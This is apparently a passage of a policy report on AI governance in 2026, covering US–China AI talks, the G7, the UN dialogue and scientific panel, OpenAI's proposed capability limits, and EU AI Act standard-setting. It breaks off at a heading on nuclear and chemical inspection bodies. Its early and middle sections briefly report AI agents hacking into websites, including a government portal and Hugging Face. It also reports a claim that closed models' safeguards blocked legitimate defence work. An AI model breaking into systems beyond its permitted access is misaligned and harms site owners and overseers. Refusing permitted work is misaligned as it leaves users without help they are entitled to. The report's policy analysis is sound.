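By the end of Xi's visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced this in a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same items seventh, in nearly identical wording apart from the name of the technology. American officials wrote "super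 intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said that both leaders had agreed to use it, while Chinese officials kept writing "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investment fund founder Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the channel. These questions are practical because OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

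A channel would help with that conversation but would not impose any limits. The September arrangements have no verification or enforcement and are not arms control, as War on the Rocks (2026) notes. Some draft treaties would create a US–China council, which would need definitions, limits and inspections. The two governments have published none of these.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second statement is much weaker, because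 an officer who orders an attack satisfies it even if drones then choose every target. Autonomous targeting was the subject of the Geneva weapons talks that same week.

VOA reported that no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but does not mention military decisions. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Yet after meeting the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

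Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He argued that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Neither leader has said what "major" or "involved" means, so an army could do this without breaking the understanding.

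Trump went further on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from September, but he gave no content, timetable or means of applying them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries. That may be true of a rule about human involvement, but a limit on training frontier models would affect the competition because it would fix how far ahead one country could be.

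Who runs the talks affects what they cover. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier round and treated AI as a specialised security problem, while Chinese officials saw the dialogue more as a way to steady the wider relationship. After the May summit the subject moved mainly to the two sides' trade negotiators, and analysts at Fudan University expected it to lean towards export controls and the governance of models. Trade negotiators meet often, which makes the channel fairly stable, but they cannot test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, the leaders' backing creates "a channel rather than a process".

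### Lunch at Évian

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine declarations. The one that dealt most directly with AI was about children. It included commitments to design systems for safety, adapt chatbots to a user's age and act together against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also called for members to move from separate national rules towards compatible ones, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In their other discussions of AI, the leaders covered supply chains, sharing information about incidents, and infrastructure.

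Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, developers of advanced AI report voluntarily on how they manage risks. Officials updated the reporting framework in May, around the time of a digital ministers' meeting, but the leaders did not mention the process in their texts a month later. Seven like-minded governments therefore agreed on the least controversial part of the subject and left out the part closest to frontier AI. They could have gone further without a treaty, since each could have promised to regulate its own developers.

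France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral AI, along with several start-ups, to a working lunch with the leaders. They discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues call the invitation unprecedented for a G7 summit. Neither the executives nor the leaders had a formal vote, because the G7 has no charter and works by agreement among its members. India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt took part as partner countries. China, which has the second-largest stock of AI computing power in the world, did not.

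### One forum for 193 states

In 2024 the UN's members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a set of technology commitments that included a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly then created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by resolution. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot adopt rules. Its first session, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, civil society, academics and technical experts. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

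Organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills, infrastructure and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. The difference makes sense because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and many worry that their citizens will have little access to the technology or say in it. In a body where every country counts equally, the majority's concern goes to the top of the agenda. If the dialogue could adopt binding rules by vote, it might well start with duties to share technology, which the United States would probably reject.

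American officials took part only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a global system of governance, controls on autonomous weapons and guaranteed access for developing countries.

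The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all the UN's regions, provided the baseline. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind.

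The co-chairs of the UN's AI panel declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that this would politicise its work on evidence. Their case is good, because a panel that told 193 governments what to do would soon have to defend its politics as well as its science. But the panel also argued that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Somebody therefore has to decide while the evidence is incomplete, and the forum that receives the panel's reports cannot make those decisions. The ozone treaty also relied on expert panels, but their reviews fed into meetings that could bind every party by vote. The AI panel has a three-year remit, longer than the dialogue it informs.

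### Two sets of partners

In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials plan to base it in Shanghai and describe it as a platform for sharing innovation and helping countries build their own AI. The 28 countries that joined China came mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). No major Western democracy signed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among policy specialists in July, where speakers noted that few of the signatories were African and thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments.

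Pax Silica, the American counterpart, deals with supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It started in December 2025 with an expressly non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Panama, joined at a second summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same event, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth.

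Countries joined each group for practical reasons. Members of the Chinese group hope for help and for models they can download and run themselves. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, according to participants in the July discussion. Both groups offer access to technology, and neither has asked its members to limit what anyone builds. The Montreal Protocol's founders also used trade to attract members, but they tied it to accepting the treaty's limits.

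One part of Pax Silica could still help with verification. To speed up shipping, the State Department plans a platform that tracks the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports. Inspectors enforcing a limit on computing power would also need to know where advanced chips had gone. A record covering only American partners would leave out China and much of its supply, so the platform's value for a wider agreement would depend on Chinese officials accepting it or keeping a comparable record.

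### Executives as members

The Évian lunch lasted a few hours, but companies have also gained permanent seats in a UN-backed body. On 2 July, Rwandan president Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and UN telecommunications agency head Doreen Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in total, include heads of state and government from countries such as Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Cohere and Qualcomm.

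The commission first met on 8 July and made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority. That is a real problem, and companies that sell chips and cloud services have no reason to disagree with governments about it. The commission cannot make binding decisions, and its membership would also make it a poor place to write limits on frontier AI, because several of the companies that would be limited have seats and most governments do not.

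In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. The Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that build a global alert system. The United States and China began with something close to the alert system, and neither has announced work on the ban or on verification.

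Other speakers doubted that the companies' interests matched everyone else's. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Clement Delangue heads Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and had been hacked by OpenAI's models that summer. He said that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff when they tried to use them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model. Roytburg adds that a few well-funded companies would find it easiest to comply with the testing and verification Altman and Amodei were proposing. That is a reasonable objection to letting those companies write the rules, though it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

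### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers adopt common standards with two elements. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. The second would require a company to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman argued that even a system that shared human aims could slip out of control if it were too far beyond human understanding.

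Altman called this a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It described the competitive disadvantage as real and said it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A common standard would let cautious companies continue without falling behind less cautious ones. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) covered the plan the same day on the news site The Next Web.

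Any such limit needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers calculate it by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the model's average loss per piece, where the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

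The result depends on how the software divides up the text. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, with a total loss of 2,600. If one model's software splits the passage into 1,300 pieces, the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4. If the other model's software splits it into 1,600, the average is 1.625 and the perplexity is 5.1. The second model looks better, although both predicted the passage equally well. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had used in training.

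OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and leave out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI has published its own figures over time, but that they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them.

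A limit based on perplexity could push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. They could then make a model more capable without improving its text prediction much, and so stay under the limit.

Governments took years to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon, but a single company can publish a proposed measure whenever it likes. OpenAI's rivals would still have to accept the measure, and the companies would all have to agree on which level is too high and who would check.

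### Who would be bound, and by whom

Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. A company that broke a voluntary promise to observe them would risk little more than its reputation. A contract would be more binding, but rivals that agree to hold back their products may break competition law unless a government permits the agreement. Neither arrangement would cover new developers, or those in China, unless they joined.

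On the same day Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. A law of this kind would bind every developer within a country's jurisdiction, including those that object, but none outside it. Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki had suggested an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, as The Decoder reported. Such an organisation would cover more developers, but governments would have to create it first. In September, OpenAI also urged policymakers to adopt lasting safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions that govern it.

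Governments have been reluctant to use the powers they already have. In June Trump signed an executive order that allows American developers to voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The EU, which has binding AI rules, postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect in August.

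The strongest constraint on a frontier model in 2026 came from one government acting alone, when American officials delayed the release of Fable 5. Countries that relied on American models had to ask for reassurance afterwards. A single government can act quickly and bind companies on its territory, but other states have no say in its decision, and it can reverse that decision just as quickly.

### Incentives, mandates and numbers

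Groups of two, seven and 193 states all failed to produce binding limits, so size cannot explain the failure. Leicht's essay *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before these talks, emphasizes incentives. The United States builds most frontier models and controls much of the chip supply, so it could change how companies develop AI through its own institutions and would gain little from a treaty. A process led by China would make Washington suspicious of anyone who joined. Middle powers have neither leverage over the two leaders nor better technical knowledge to offer.

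Leicht also thinks verification requires the leading powers to give up too much. Inspectors might need to see model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, or to know how much computing power was used in training. Both are commercial and strategic secrets. He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is and change their minds as it improves, so leaders may reopen a compromise that technical officials reached a year earlier. He points to the EU's AI Act, which almost failed after AI became a major political issue partway through the negotiations.

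Much of 2026 fits this account. American officials preferred to act at home, sent a low-level delegation to the UN and bargained with China through trade negotiators. Two months of US–China diplomacy offer better evidence, because the outcome changed while the number of states stayed the same. In September Trump wanted to leave AI where it was, and in November he promised joint guardrails, though so far only his words have changed. Something other than group size moved him, perhaps the security incidents, domestic politics or the improvement in relations.

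The mandates also help to explain the results. The UN dialogue had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the panel's co-chairs avoided even making recommendations. But governments choose the mandates, and those opposed to binding rules had good reason to create a forum that could not make them. A different mandate would have mattered only if the United States and China had wanted to use it, or if other states had been ready to go ahead without them.

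By the panel's figures, the other 191 states in a forum of 193 together have about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so they could do little alone. Suppose negotiators copied the Montreal Protocol and let a treaty take effect once its members had two-thirds of that computing power. The United States, with 75%, could meet or block that condition alone. China, with 15%, could do neither. To make both countries necessary, the threshold would have to be above 85%, the most that is possible without China. At 90%, the two could meet it without any other state. A forum of two could therefore cover most of the activity, but only if both countries wanted limits.

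The estimate counts only the 500 largest supercomputers, and the shares can change because chips can move to other countries. It still explains why China's absence weakens anything the G7 does, and why specialists in the July discussion expected little from the UN without US–China cooperation on particular issues.

The talks between the United States and China moved faster than the UN's. The United States proposed its notification mechanism and agreed on a channel with China within the same week, whereas the UN's consultations took six months to prepare a two-day discussion. This is consistent with small groups settling things faster, though the channel was also a very light commitment. The comparison can't show how size would affect talks on real limits, because no group attempted any in 2026. The United States was also present in all three forums, so its reluctance would have produced the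 same result in each, whatever their size.

### From a hotline to a treaty

A channel that sets no limits may still lead to firmer commitments. Political scientists call such a channel a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline, which American officials used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. War on the Rocks traces a development from the hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which Washington and Moscow extended to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

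GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime, but start with narrow risk reduction and build from there, as they did in civil aviation and disease surveillance. It lists four dangers that governments in very different systems already worry about: attacks on infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also notes that several national frameworks and bills use about 10²⁶ computing operations as a marker for the most advanced models.

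The nuclear history offers only limited support for this. The risk reduction centres came 24 years after the hotline and were still a means of communication. The treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, starting in 1972, came out of separate negotiations, and each side could check the other's launchers by satellite, which cannot be done for what a data centre is training. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such agreement in 2023, after invading Ukraine. War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself.

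Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave the president more room to approve talks. That confidence also makes a limit less attractive, since a limit could cost the United States its lead. The channel depends heavily on the two presidents getting on. According to an analyst CNA interviewed, Chinese officials see Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, but his party has just lost both houses of Congress. The politics could also push towards limits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

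The channel could contribute most by settling definitions. To use it, officials must decide what counts as an incident and how quickly to report one, and inspectors under any later treaty would need the same answers. GCSP suggests a list that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm and serious loss of control, with reports due within about 72 hours. New York has already set a similar deadline for companies. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on testing models before release. Shared testing methods would also be useful later.

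Leicht expects agreements to come after a shock, in hurried meetings between leaders, and to deal with one narrow danger at a time. He therefore recommends preparing short texts that leaders could adopt quickly and separately. His main example is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which both China and Russia supported. That deal did not last, even though it concerned a single country and inspectors could check compliance.

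## European AI standards: a small drafting group inside a large committee

None of the talks in 2026 put a legal duty on an AI company. The EU's AI Act does, but it states many duties in general terms. For example, a company that provides a high-risk AI system, such as software for choosing job applicants, must have a quality management system. Technical standards supply the details. A large committee of experts writes them, and national standards bodies approve them by vote. By October 2025 the work was so late that the organisations in charge asked a small group of experts to finish six of the drafts.

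### From request to vote

The two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are private bodies whose 34 members are the national standards bodies of the 27 EU countries and seven others, including Britain and Turkey. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which has five working groups for subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

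A standard that supports an EU law goes through six stages:

1. The European Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements the standard must cover.
2. A working group writes a draft by consensus. Experts who dislike an editor's answer to their comments can ask the group to reconsider.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry. National bodies have twelve weeks to vote and comment, and anyone else can comment through them.
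4. The working group revises the draft, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote.
5. CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish the standard.
6. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 organisations, including the trade unions and the consumer group ANEC, that can comment on JTC 21's drafts at the enquiry stage but have no vote.

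A draft passes only if enough national bodies vote for it and their countries have a large enough share of the population. A few populous countries can therefore defeat a draft that most members support. EU governments pass laws under a similar rule, which requires the support of 55% of the countries with 65% of the population.

An outvoted body must still adopt the finished text unchanged as its national standard. In this respect the majority binds the minority more firmly than at a treaty conference, where an outvoted state can decline to ratify.

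### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

No company has to follow a European standard. But once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company that chooses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is easier.

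The EU's Court of Justice has treated standards cited by the Commission as part of EU law since a 2016 ruling, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The text JTC 21 writes can therefore have legal consequences, but the committee cannot make a binding decision itself, because its standards have legal effect only if the Commission cites them.

The Commission uses this position to influence the drafts. It told the EU's Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. It had also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, because the standard and the Act rested on different ideas of risk. In late 2025 its reviewers found so many shortcomings in the draft on cybersecurity that the drafting team had to rewrite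 it. Once a standard is cited, EU governments and the European Parliament can object to it, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

The Commission may also write "common specifications" when standards are missing or poor. Like a reserve vote, this power could push a slow committee to agree. But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it did not plan to use the power and might issue guidance instead, so the committee was under little pressure from it.

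### Six late drafts

The Commission's first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. A second request moved it to August 2026, when the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply. The committee's secretariat, in a presentation to government officials titled *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), attributed the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time that consensus takes, and the many new experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations may be right, since a committee can have 200 members but only a few who can write a testable requirement.

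The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, stepped in that autumn. On 30 September 2025 they postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Meeting jointly on 14–16 October, they took two more drastic decisions:

- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".
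- After a positive enquiry, a draft could go straight to publication without a Formal Vote. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, and argued that they had to balance timely delivery against inclusiveness and consensus. They noted that every draft would still go to a public enquiry. This public step distinguishes the process from the Council of Europe's closed drafting group.

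MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people in the work opposed the decision. The law firm CMS reported that committee members warned the decision could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A working group normally decides when its own draft is ready, but under the boards' plan it could only comment on wording that a few colleagues had already settled. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

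It is unclear how much the small group wrote. ETUC's newsletters from December 2025 and February 2026 describe editors and working groups still handling comments on the main drafts in the usual way.

### A unanimous draft that failed

On 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting, the working group on quality management agreed unanimously on its draft. On 30 October the draft became the first of the AI Act standards to go to enquiry. The national bodies voted it down in January 2026. Too few members voted in favour, they represented too small a share of the population, and the draft drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC (2026). The drafting experts' agreement therefore did not predict how the national bodies would vote.

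The boards' shortcut may even have made a "no" vote more likely. In the ordinary procedure, a national body that broadly likes a draft can vote yes, send its comments and check the revised text at the Formal Vote. Under the shortcut, a successful enquiry could lead to immediate publication, leaving the comments for a later version. A body that wanted changes first therefore had a good reason to vote no. There is no direct evidence that any national body reasoned this way, and the 1,288 comments suggest that many readers simply found the draft unready.

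The project's editor proposed an answer to every comment, and the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to consider requests for further changes. A second vote closed on 11 June (catalogue record in CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, EN 18286, on 12 July, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). EN 18286 was the first standard to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

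The draft standard's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems, without singling any out. The final scope adds that the standard is intended mainly for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service.

The first standard to appear went through two votes, with a revision in between, and still met the boards' target of late 2026. The second vote came less than five months after the failed enquiry ended.

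### The other drafts

CEN-CENELEC's announcement did not name the six delayed drafts. Catalogue records and national comment pages show that the other main standards are all further behind.

| Standard | Sent to enquiry | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | October 2025 | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 May 2026 | Publication expected in January 2027 |
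| Risk management | May 2026 | German comment period closed on 11 November 2026 |
| Trustworthiness, part 1 | 28 May 2026 | Publication expected in May 2027 |

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, reached enquiry eight months after the due date in its catalogue record. *prEN 18229-1*, the part of the trustworthiness draft that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, reached enquiry fifteen months after its due date.

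Much of the time spent on the risk management draft went to review and approval. The working group reviewed more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions and finished the text in December 2025. The draft then went to the Commission for assessment while the committee approved a change of scope, and the enquiry began about five months later. Finland's comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to the Finnish standards body (SFS, 2026). Germany's did not open until 11 September (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). A faster drafting group would not have shortened any of these later steps.

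The EU gave the committee more time by changing the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should apply only once standards and other support were ready. Slow drafting could then have delayed, at least for a while, a law that elected politicians had already passed. The version agreed in May 2026 has fixed dates instead. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

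### Who can afford to take part

Trade unions' broader complaint predates the small drafting group. In slides for an event run by CEN-CENELEC (2026), ETUC argued that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Unions can try to influence the vote through national bodies, but ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34 members. It can also submit a formal opinion on a draft, a right it described as "nice to have" but of limited force.

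The meeting schedule supports the complaint. In January 2026, review meetings on four drafts took about seven days, and the London meeting on a fifth draft was scheduled to last another five. A large company can assign a full-time employee to this work, but a small charity that sends its only AI specialist loses that person for weeks.

The Commission covers some of the cost, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €366,000 to ETUC and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies. These sums are for all their standards work, not only AI. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote the quality management standard, so an organisation with modest means can gain influence if it concentrates on one subject.

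It is hard to say how far large companies dominate JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few of them dominate it. The Commission answered with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people replied, and ETUC acknowledges that the sample may not be representative. A head count also doesn't measure how much each person writes.

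Outsiders cannot check who employs the experts, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish this information. Even on the committee's internal platform, officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the campaigners that the committee's minutes are also private, for reasons of data protection and copyright (European Ombudsman).

Corporate Europe Observatory wants the same rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain why experts shouldn't have to name their employers. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance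 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The international committee's thresholds

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have their own joint AI committee, SC 42. It had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

Each national body has one vote in SC 42, whatever its country's population. Some register as participating members, who are expected to vote, and others as observers. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count.

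The second test is usually harder to pass. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 20 votes in favour satisfy the first test, but the 10 votes against are a third of the total, so the draft fails the second. It needs 23 votes in favour, so eight votes against are enough to block it.

The European shortcut resembles an established ISO rule, under which a committee can skip the final vote if the draft passes its enquiry and needs no technical changes. If the committee makes technical changes, it must hold another vote. The European boards instead proposed to publish first and make the changes later. A bad vote also has smaller consequences at ISO, because countries can ignore an international standard. The EU attaches no presumption of conformity to one unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it.

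SC 42 is not obviously faster. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, its members approved amendments adding generative AI to its basic terminology, but still asked for changes to the text.

### The code for frontier models

JTC 21's standards do not cover frontier models. The Commission requested standards only for high-risk systems, and the AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, based on what they can do (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)). A company could train and release the most capable model in the world without any of these standards applying to it, unless it also offered a high-risk system.

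For general-purpose models, the EU relies on a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, among them Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's AI panel. They took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, and issued three drafts before the final text. Participants could argue for changes but had no vote on the wording.

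The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Among other things, signatories must assess dangerous capabilities and write a safety framework. They must also say who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance.

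The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a whole report on how to interpret that last commitment, and it includes a checklist for companies.

Each company decides whether to sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does. Signing gives less protection than following a cited standard, because the code carries no presumption of conformity.

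| Procedure | Who writes | Who approves | Effect in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| European standard | Working groups of JTC 21 | National bodies, by number and population | Presumption of conformity, once cited |
| International standard | Working groups of SC 42 | National bodies, one vote each | None by itself |
| Code of Practice | 13 independent experts | The Commission and EU governments assess it, and companies sign or refuse | Helps signatories to show compliance |

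The chairs finished in just over nine months, while the first JTC 21 standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. This is partly because a standard has to contain requirements that an auditor can test, while the code often lets companies choose their own methods. The chairs could also settle disputes themselves, and companies that disliked the result could stay out. JTC 21 needs the agreement of national bodies that will all have to adopt the standard.

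### What a small group speeds up

A small drafting group can save time when the delay comes from writing. It can choose between rival versions of a clause and keep the terminology consistent, and newcomers do not have to learn how to draft standards first. The cybersecurity draft, which the Commission found inadequate, may well have needed this kind of help.

But the evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the delay came after the writing, while experts answered comments, Commission officials assessed the drafts, and national bodies ran their consultations. If a small group settles the wording without the people who will later vote on it, those voters will raise their objections during the enquiry, when each one takes longer to resolve. The quality management draft drew 1,288 comments even though its whole working group supported it, and a text written by a few people could easily draw more.

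The boards' decision to use a drafting group reduced the working groups' control over the text but left the national bodies' votes intact. Skipping the Formal Vote would remove the stage at which those bodies can check whether the drafters have dealt with their objections.

Limiting the drafting group to "already active" experts also favours those whose employers can pay for their participation. Unions and consumer groups have no vote at any stage, so their influence depends on getting comments accepted before the text is final. If comments are deferred to the next version, a charity that commented during the enquiry may wait years for an answer, while a company with a member in the drafting group has already contributed to the text.

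## Executive councils that oversee inspections: nuclear and chemical weapons

International inspectors check compliance in nuclear and chemical arms control, whereas JTC 21's experts write rules for AI companies but do not inspect them. In each field, an executive organ of a few dozen states decides how to respond to what the inspectors find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons.

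### How states get a seat

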